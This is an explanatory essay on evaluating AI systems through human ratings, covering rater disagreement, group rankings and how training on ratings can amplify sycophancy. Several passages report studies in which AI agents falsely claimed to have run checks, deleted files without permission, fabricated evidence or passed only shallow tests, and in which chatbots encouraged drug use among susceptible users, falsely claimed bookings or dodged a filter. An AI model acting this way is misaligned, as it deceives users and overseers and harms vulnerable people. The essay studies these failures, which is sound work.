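For each signal, Arena compares a model's average with the average expected from a model picked at random. If users approve 70% of a model's tasks and the random-pick average is 62%, the model's improvement is 8 percentage points. Because users get models at random, the difference can't come from some models attracting easier tasks. Arena then averages the signals into one ranking. It revised the signals in November 2026.

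The five signals give a developer much more information than a single vote. A model that frustrates people but eventually completes the task will score low on praise and high on confirmed success. Yet three of the signals depend on the user's reaction, including confirmed success, which requires only that the user believes the task is done. The other two come from the logs and measure whether the agent used its tools competently, but an agent could run every command without an error and still calculate the wrong tax.

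Arena also found that some agents presented incomplete work as complete instead of saying what was missing. In October 2026 it published an Alignment Index, which compares how 27 models behaved in 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations did better than older ones. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had never run.

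Users' votes are unlikely to catch these failures reliably. Suppose two agents fix the same program. One reports that it couldn't run the tests, and the other falsely reports that it ran them and they all passed. A user who reads only the two reports will probably prefer the second agent. If that agent also deleted an old folder that the user won't need until next month, the vote won't reflect that either. The session log shows both the missing test run and the deletion right away, so an evaluator who wants to penalise them has to inspect the log rather than wait for complaints.

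## Why different people rate the same system differently

When one person rates a chatbot 8 out of 10 and another rates it 5, one of them may have answered carelessly and would give a different rating tomorrow. The second person may also be a harsh rater who rarely gives more than a 6. Or the two may want different things, such as a thorough answer and a short one. An evaluator can average out carelessness by collecting more ratings, and can correct for harshness with a statistical model. Neither method resolves a difference in what people want, and averaging the ratings hides it.

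*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement as noise when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear instructions, and as signal when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. An evaluator usually needs more than one rating per person to distinguish the two.

### Asking the same people twice

Suppose system X beats system Y in 60% of votes. Everyone might be nearly indifferent and pick X with a probability of 0.6, or 60% of people might firmly prefer X and the rest firmly prefer Y. Having each person vote again would distinguish these cases. Nearly indifferent people would repeat their first choice only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while people with firm preferences would nearly always repeat theirs.

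*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people repeat their own judgments. Participants compared pairs of answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. People who had called one answer much better mostly stood by it, but "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out when they tested models. A plain preference vote gives slight and strong preferences the same weight, so some of the disagreement between voters probably comes from near-ties that the same person might judge differently another day.

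Three days is a sensible gap between ratings because it is long enough for people to forget some of their answers but too short for their standards to rise much.

Comparing groups of raters can also help separate real differences from noise. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on half of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed with each other, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Carelessness is a less likely explanation when both members of each group agree, but two people can agree by chance, and nobody judged the same pair twice. The 9.2% therefore includes some noise as well as real differences between experts and crowd workers.

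### Correcting for harsh raters

Exam boards have long had to deal with strict and lenient markers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply one of their methods, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of AI output. The model estimates how likely a rater is to give a score of k rather than k − 1:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for k

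Each rater has their own thresholds, so the model can also identify people who avoid the ends of the scale or use little else.

Adjusting for how harsh each rater is only works if raters score some of the same systems. Suppose Ana rates X at 7 and Y at 5, while Ben rates X at 5 and Y at 3. They agree that X is two points better than Y, but Ben is two points harsher. If Ana had rated only Y and Ben only X, both systems would have scored 5, and no calculation could have shown that X was better.

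Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analyzed 6,312 ratings of news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities. Three raters were consistently lenient, three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. By average score, a language model trained on human-written summaries ranked above one trained on human feedback. Their order reversed in a statistical model that ignored these rater effects, and the ranking changed further when the researchers included them. Rater effects therefore explain only part of the change, and the researchers had no independent measure of quality to show which ranking was best.

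Some raters were also harsher towards some sources than towards others. A rater who is harsh towards only one system, rather than all of them, may dislike that system. An evaluator who corrects for each rater's severity separately for each system could therefore erase a real preference.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove rater effects. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech and found that the language models differed systematically from human raters in severity and in how they used the scale.

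How harshly people judge has little effect on which system they vote for, so when two groups of voters consistently prefer different systems, the most likely reason is that they want different things or use the systems for different purposes.

### HUMAINE: age, politics and ethnicity

The HUMAINE leaderboard is the largest attempt to measure such differences with recruited participants. To build it, Petrova and colleagues recruited roughly 23,000 people from the United States and the United Kingdom, in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Participants compared 28 models in conversations on topics they chose themselves, with a median length of six turns.

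The researchers extended the Bradley-Terry model with an adjustment for each group. For a particular participant, model A's advantage over model B is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

Here θ is an AI model's general strength and u is the sum of three adjustments, for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. Separate adjustments make it possible to attribute a preference to the right characteristic, even though every participant has all three. The statistical model is hierarchical, so it pulls a group's estimates towards the average unless the data clearly support a difference. A further parameter accounts for ties.

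Finally, the researchers weighted the groups by census figures. If people over 55 made up a fifth of participants but a third of adults, their preferences would count for a third of the result.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 on overall preference. The groups differed in how they ranked the models:

| Participants divided by | Average shift in a model's rank |
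|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's model Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants.

Shifts in rank can exaggerate differences in taste. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in preference could move one several places. But this applies to all three rows of the table, and the groups were similar in size, so it doesn't easily explain why age had about twice the effect of ethnicity. Older people may have wanted different answers or asked about different things.

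Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety so often that HUMAINE provides much less evidence about whether groups disagree on safety. Older people also found it harder to choose, with ties on how well the models did the task rising from 32% in the youngest group to 39% in the oldest.

The statistical model adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it would miss a preference found only among, say, young Republicans. It also leaves out gender and education. Census weights can't correct for other ways in which people who do paid online studies differ from everyone else. Petrova and her two co-authors work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and benefits if developers conclude that they need representative paid samples. The researchers have released the data, so others can check the results.

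### Differences between and within countries

An earlier study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), covered many more countries with far fewer people. Its 1,500 participants, English speakers born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. The researchers asked for some conversations about values or controversial subjects, where they expected people to disagree.

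The ranking depended on who took part and what they talked about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but not when people could talk about anything. Random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings, so some of the regional shifts are probably noise.

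Kirk and colleagues then simulated small panels choosing one model for everybody. Panels of 100 men tended to choose worse models for Americans as a whole than representative panels of the same size did. Panels of 100 white people seemed to do slightly better than representative ones on the population average, but their choices left non-white participants worse off, which an evaluator looking only at the average would miss.

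Even the most popular model among US participants had a 45% chance of getting a participant's highest rating when it appeared with other models. With four answers, chance alone would give about 25%, so the model was popular, but most people still preferred another answer. As Jha points out, PRISM has only one participant per conversation. It therefore can't show how much of this disagreement would remain if the same people rated the same answers again.

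A newer study gave many people the same answers to choose from. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had written or edited three of the four to express different values, for instance a religious, a secular and a balanced reply to someone who is grieving.

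People disagreed widely within every country, so you can't reliably predict what somebody wants from where they live. Each person's position rests on only a handful of choices per type of value, so chance makes some people look more extreme than they are. But chance can't explain the narrow range of the language models' answers. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the range they covered matched only 41% of participants' preferences.

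Every preference vote is limited to the answers on offer. If a voter wants religious comfort and neither answer offers it, the vote records which secular answer they disliked less. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that telling a model to write four answers with diverse values gave people a more varied choice than sampling from 21 models. They used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons, with at least ten people judging each of more than 2,500 sets of answers.

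### What pooling hides

Suppose that 100 people try two assistants, X and Y, and rate each out of 10.

| People | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7 | 6 |
| 40 | 2 | 9 |
| Average of all 100 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

X wins 60 of the 100 votes, which would put it about 70 points ahead on Arena's scale. But average satisfaction is 5.0 for X and 7.2 for Y. Most of X's supporters would be nearly as happy with Y, while the other 40 people can hardly use X, and the votes don't capture either fact.

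The averages are only meaningful if a 2 from one person means the same as a 2 from another. Perhaps the 40 people always use the ends of the scale, and give a 2 and a 9 where the others would give a 6 and a 7. On the others' scale, the averages would be 6.6 for X and 6.4 for Y, putting X ahead. To find out, the evaluator could have the same people rate several other systems, or ask something more concrete, such as whether they would stop using the product if it switched to X.

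*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the data. In the paper's example, the hidden context is family income. A company asks high-school students which answers they like from a college-admissions chatbot. Most of the chatbot's users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. The votes therefore count against mentioning the grant, even though the information only slightly annoys the majority and is extremely valuable to the rest.

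They prove that when many such votes are pooled and each pair of options counts equally, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by their Borda count. This is an old voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against every other option. The result can depend on which other options are present. Suppose a third assistant, Z, joins the comparison:

| People | Order of preference |
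|---|---|
| 60 | X, then Y, then Z |
| 40 | Y, then Z, then X |

X wins 60% against Y and 60% against Z, so its Borda count is 0.6. Y wins 40% against X but 100% against Z, so its count is 0.7. Y is now first, although a majority prefers X to either of the others and nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

In this case, the Borda count favours the assistant with the higher average satisfaction, because including Z lets voters show that they rank X last. But rankings don't record how much more someone likes one assistant than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average satisfaction from pairwise votes alone, even with unlimited votes. The Borda ranking does match that order if people's departures from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every option. This condition may roughly hold when the disagreement is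 mostly noise, but not when 40% of people strongly dislike one assistant.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to vote dishonestly. If X's 60 supporters pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's count would fall to 0.4 and X would be first again.

### One ranking for everyone

A single ranking is easy to read and uses every vote, so it has less random error than rankings based on parts of the data. It can also stay the same across groups of raters who disagree about individual answers. In Jha's data, experts and crowd workers often disagreed in this way, but their votes put the six models in the same order.

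Jha calculates that this was partly luck. With six models, changing the group of raters would alter the order about 28% of the time. This rises to 86% with ten models spread evenly over the same range, and to almost 100% with twenty. Many of those changes would be swaps between nearly equal models, which matter little to someone choosing an assistant. A more serious problem is that a single ranking can consistently put the majority's favourite above a system that a large minority needs, and collecting more votes won't correct this.

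### Rankings by group

Separate rankings are most useful when a company already knows a relevant difference between its users, such as their language. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Votes were much more consistent within a language than across all languages. Grok 4, one of the top five models overall, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

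Some of these differences may come from small samples. The analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes, in which each of 52 models would appear about twice. Moondra and colleagues also report that five rankings together cover 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the single ranking. A vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts it well. This test is generous, because for every decisive vote, either a given ranking or its exact reverse would place the winner higher.

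*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it tests its results on votes set aside for that purpose. Taking language into account improved the results for the worst-served language group, so at least some of the differences are real.

Group rankings can still mislead individuals. A 60-year-old who likes Magistral Medium gets worse advice from the ranking for older people than from the one for younger people. Rankings by ethnicity or politics would also require companies to collect sensitive data, and might encourage them to treat a group's average taste as if it were shared by everyone in the group.

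### Personal rankings

A personal ranking avoids stereotypes, but few people vote often enough to produce one. In an early set of Arena data, only 115 of 13,383 users had voted at least 25 times. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of these 115 users. The average correlation between the personal rankings and the overall ranking was 0.43 with the Elo method, which updates scores after every vote, and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model.

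The researchers conclude that the overall ranking fails most users. But both methods used the same votes, so the large gap between 0.43 and 0.04 must come from the calculation, not from people's tastes. These users asked about 59 questions each on average, so each model appeared about six times per person. A model that a user liked exactly as much as its rivals could easily win two or four of those six comparisons by chance. To measure how personal the tastes are, they could split each user's votes in half, rank the models from each half, and check whether the two rankings resemble each other more than they resemble the overall one.

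Even with enough votes, a personal ranking can reward models for agreeing with the voter. Petrova and colleagues cite a finding by Li and others that people are less sensitive to errors and favour answers that share their stance. Suppose one model leans towards progressive views and another towards conservative ones. In a pooled ranking, the votes they win by agreeing with people partly cancel out. In a personal ranking, the model that shares the voter's politics would rank near the top, even if it was less accurate. Pooling does not correct for a model that flatters everyone, which gains in both kinds of ranking.

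One way to reduce this risk is to let people choose which types of prompt count, without ranking the systems by their opinions alone. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes an interface in which users select and weight types of prompt, and the ranking changes accordingly. A lawyer could give legal writing most of the weight, but the votes would still come from many people with different views.

### A floor for the worst-served group

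An evaluator can also try to make sure that no large group does badly. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) consider six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The Bradley-Terry model puts a, b and c at the top, so 40% of people who try only the top three would see only models they dislike. The researchers also construct a second population with the same pairwise results, in which everybody's favourite is among the top three. An evaluator who has only the pooled votes can't tell which population they came from.

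The proposed rule is that no model outside the top k should be preferred to all k by more than 1/k of users. The top three in the first population break this rule, because 40% of people prefer f to all of them and the limit is a third. Moving f into the top three would fix this. However, the method needs roughly k or more votes from each user, and most Arena users don't vote that often. The proven guarantee is also too loose to be useful for a top ten, since it allows up to 16/10 of users to be dissatisfied. In tests based on Arena data, the method did much better than the guarantee.

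Khalaf and colleagues assign each model a probability instead of a rank. They choose the probabilities so that a model drawn at random according to them has the highest possible win rate in the group where it does worst. On the Arena votes, their method gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro when they ignored groups, but split it among four models when they protected every language group. Protecting groups helped the worst-served groups and slightly hurt the best-served ones, both on Arena and on HUMAINE, where the groups were based on ethnicity.

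The result depends on which groups the evaluator decides to protect, and a small group with noisy votes can determine it. Guaranteeing each group a minimum win rate also doesn't guarantee it a minimum level of satisfaction. In the example with X and Y, Khalaf and colleagues' method would choose each assistant with probability one half, because each group votes unanimously for a different one. The 40 people who dislike X would then give an average rating of 5.5. If everyone got Y, nobody's rating would fall below 6, but an evaluator can only learn that from ratings.

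A company that can offer both assistants may not have to choose. If all 100 people picked the one they preferred, their average satisfaction would be 7.8, higher than with either assistant alone.

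## What happens when systems are trained on ratings

Leaderboards use ratings to compare finished systems, but developers also use ratings to change how a system behaves through training. Training makes many small adjustments to the system to raise its ratings, so the system tends to learn any available way of pleasing raters without giving better answers.

### How ratings enter training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a program that scores an answer to a prompt. Most reward models use the same Bradley-Terry model as Arena, with a score for each answer instead of each system. The system in training then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the system from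 becoming too different from its original version. In a simpler method, best-of-N, the system writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score.

Developers can also use reactions from ordinary users. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on an answer, which users did for about one message in 1,000. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version.

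They then trained three versions that differed only in how much weight the heart score had alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to the versions in an A/B test on the live product.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

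Users often give a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so the reward model learned to associate hearts with goodbyes. The version with the largest weight sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason, and it repeatedly said goodbye to one user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The version that got the most hearts had the worst helpfulness score, and Han and colleagues preferred the middle version. They had picked hearts as a signal partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. But this correlation doesn't show that training a chatbot to collect hearts makes people come back.

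Live tests can shape a system in the same way without a reward model if a company keeps each new version that raises the share of thumbs-up ratings.

### How much of the gain is real

Suppose that an answer's rating is the sum of its quality and its appeal, like success and charm in the earlier model, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. When a developer selects answers by rating, the expected share of the gain that is real quality is

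var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(appeal))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If quality and appeal vary equally, the share is one half. With standard deviations of 1, the best-rated of 100 answers will be about 3.5 points above average, and half of that will be quality.

If the system improves until its answers differ only half as much in quality, the share of rating variance that comes from quality drops to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or one fifth. The best-rated of 100 answers is rated about 2.8 points above average, but only about 0.6 points of that come from quality. Training on ratings can therefore help a weak system a lot but a strong one very little.

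So far, selection always improves quality at least slightly. That can change if appeal does harm that raters don't notice, for instance when an answer sounds more confident because it leaves out a warning. If every point of appeal costs h points of quality in this hidden way, the share becomes

(var(visible quality) − h × var(appeal)) / (var(visible quality) + var(appeal))

With h = 0.5 and equal spreads, each point gained in rating raises real quality by 0.25 points on average. If the spread of visible quality halves, each point gained lowers real quality by 0.2 points on average. Ratings rise in both cases, so the developer can't tell from them which case applies.

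In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that, in an idealised version of RLHF, light training makes a behaviour more common if that behaviour is associated with higher reward among the original system's answers. Sycophancy therefore increases if answers that agree with a user's false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it.

How much training increases sycophancy depends on how common it already was. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one, training at a strength of 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7. A system that endorsed a false belief 20% of the time would then do so 40% of the time, while one that started at 1% would only reach 2.7%.

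### Whether the ratings favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of crowd workers' choices published by Anthropic, and used GPT-4 to describe how the answers differed on 23 features. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points.

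Training on such data had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy increased as Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. But when Sharma, Tong and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't have been the only cause.

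Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They compared HH-RLHF with votes from Chatbot Arena and with Community Alignment, the five-country data set that Zhang, Milli and colleagues built to capture different values.

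| Data set | People chose the more agreeable answer | Both equally agreeable | People chose the less agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the answers differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two data sets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. This counts against the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn it from them.

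However, when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer beat the less agreeable one by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but lost by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Arena's voters had usually written the prompt themselves, and people most want support on claims of this kind. A reward model could also learn to favour agreement in general from harmless data, because if most users in a data set are right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons.

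Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A reward model that seems sound on average can therefore still make a system more sycophantic on about a third of such prompts.

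A test on a more recent model found neither effect. In their study of Claude's users, Sharma, McCain and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, designed to draw out answers that could lead users to think or act against their own judgment. A reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness then picked the best answer to each prompt. Selecting answers this way neither reduced the share of such answers nor increased it much. The reward model was less biased than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which favoured these conversations. Developers now also train on synthetic data written to follow a set of principles, so users' preferences are only one influence on a current model.

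### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

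OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including adjustments to memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This fits the formula, because adding a signal that responds strongly to appeal lowers the share of any gain that is real. But OpenAI doesn't report testing the ratings separately from the other changes, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

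Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they weren't checking for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

The live test was a poor safeguard because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs up. A model that has learned to please users will usually get good ratings from them. The testers' unease was also based on their experience of the model, but they knew how it was supposed to behave and had spent a long time with it. OpenAI had no rule for weighing a few testers' impressions against favourable data from users.

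OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when live tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. An earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period should help with advice that people come to regret, but it may not help with flattery, since users of the flattering chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment felt better understood as the weeks went by.

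### Answers that are more convincing but no more correct

Researchers need tasks with known solutions to find out whether training improves answers or only makes them look better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used questions about long texts and programming problems. They trained small models on each task and asked people to judge answers the models gave before and after training. The judges had three minutes per question or ten per program, and earned more when they were right.

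| Task and source of the reward | Change in people's approval | Wrong judgments before training | Wrong judgments after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, people's verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases, but people accepted wrong answers more often. When the reward was based on verdicts about arguments, judges accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The models had learned to choose evidence selectively or make it up, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the few simple checks people tended to run.

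These models were far weaker than today's, and people with more time would have caught more errors. However, the result doesn't depend on raters liking flattery, since the judges wanted the right answer and were paid to find it. El and Zou (2025) found a similar conflict in *Moloch's Bargain*, where they trained language models to compete for customers, voters and social media audiences. The models developed misaligned behaviour even when instructed to stay truthful.

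### Manipulating only the users it works on

A model might also learn to treat some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a small group, described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to do it.

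Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their drug use while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging drug use with all users would lose far more thumbs up than it gained, but a model that can tell the groups apart gets good ratings from both. Its average rating looks excellent, and someone who tests the chatbot as an ordinary user sees nothing wrong.

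Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity also did not detect the behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original. Williams and colleagues mixed conventional safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to stop the behaviour and made some models look safer on the tests.

Researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired with a travel chatbot whose booking tool was broken. The chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking when trained without the filter, but with the filter it learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This tactic was harder for the filter to recognise as dishonest.

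The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the experiment can't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. It does show that training can teach a model to single out a small susceptible group, if one exists and the model has clues to who belongs to it. Assistants that remember their users have many such clues. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching user profile directly before the question, 14 recent models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often. Inappropriate agreement is much milder than manipulation, and the models had no further training.

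### Better-informed raters

One remedy is to improve the ratings before training on them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of answers to users with a misconception. One answer agreed persuasively with the user, and the other corrected the user and explained why. The workers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the correction but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Adding more raters of the same kind would therefore help least with the harder misconceptions, where users most need correcting. Raters with more time, sources or expertise should do better, but they cost more.

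Shapira and colleagues suggest that the person who writes a prompt shouldn't also rate the answers, because a user who holds a false belief tends to reward answers that share it. They haven't tested this, and using other raters would lose information that only the participant has.

The Community Alignment figures suggest that choosing different raters, prompts and instructions can nearly remove the preference for agreement. But the data sets differed in all three, as well as in the answers, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on each data set to see whether the resulting systems differed.

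The way a correction is written also affects how a reward model scores it. Claude 2's reward model scored persuasive agreement with a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than agreement, although agreement still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a preference against unexplained corrections.

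### Ratings after the consequences

Raters can also wait until they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products while the customer could not. They trained one version on ratings that AI judges gave right after the conversation. They trained the other on ratings the judges gave after a language model had simulated what happened next, such as the customer discovering that the new television lacked 8K resolution.

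In one set of simulations, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while the real value of customers' purchases fell below zero, which corresponds to a negative share in the formula. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one version or the other.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
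|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once buyers knew what they had bought (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

An evaluator who only asked people right after the chat would have found no meaningful difference between the chatbots. The simulated outcome didn't depend on what the chatbot had said, so the chatbot gained nothing by raising false hopes.

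This is the strongest result for any of the remedies, but shopping is an easy case. Each person had one stated requirement, and the product either met it or didn't. The consequences of leaving a partner or changing careers are much harder to simulate, and users who have adopted a false belief may never learn that it is false.

### Penalties for sycophancy

A developer can also subtract points whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such answers more common. In the earlier example, where agreeing answers scored one point too high, the penalty is one point, and it brings the rate of agreement back from 40% to 20%. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy that was there before training.

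They haven't trained a model with this penalty, but they cite work from 2024 in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. Agreement is hard to measure reliably, because a program has to recognise when the user is wrong and distinguish a neutral answer from an implicit endorsement. Training against the penalty will reward any form of agreement that the program fails to detect, much as the travel chatbot learned a form of dishonesty that its filter missed. A penalty on all agreement would be worse, because it would teach the system to contradict people who are right.

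Developers who use such penalties may also not know how much usefulness they give up. Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty changes the trained system as little as possible, but no one has yet tested whether it preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder penalty does.

### Verifiable rewards

When a computer can check the result, as with a program or a booking, a developer can reward the result instead of using ratings. Sharma, Tong and colleagues estimated what a perfect check on truthfulness could achieve. They told a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, then used either Claude 2's reward model or an ideal judge that always preferred the truth to select one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers the reward model selected were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge. The experiment only selected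 among finished answers, so it doesn't show what training with the ideal judge would do.

Replacing ratings with a check only helps if the check covers what the developer cares about. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward came from tests instead of human ratings. A program earned it by passing the two simplest of its tests, which the researchers chose to imitate how people check code. The models learned to pass those two but hardly improved on the full set, which had 34 tests on average.

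No such check exists when the purpose of an interaction is the experience itself, so a developer who wants to train for that experience still has to ask people about it.

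## When experience belongs in an evaluation, and how to combine it with outcomes

In some uses of AI, the participant's experience matters more than any result an outsider could check. Someone who plays cards with a bot wants to have a pleasant time, and someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day may only want comfort. In other uses, both matter. A person who writes a wedding speech with an assistant wants a good speech, but may also want it to be their own.

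### Experience as the goal

The maker of a card game needs to know when Hanabi players prefer the bot they score lower with, but a team that needs points would choose the wrong bot if it relied on that preference.

Participants know best how an interaction felt, but they are less reliable about why it felt that way, and they can't yet know its later effects. A lonely man can accurately report that he enjoyed talking to a companion app, but an evaluator also has to ask him about the rest of his week to learn whether he is less lonely.

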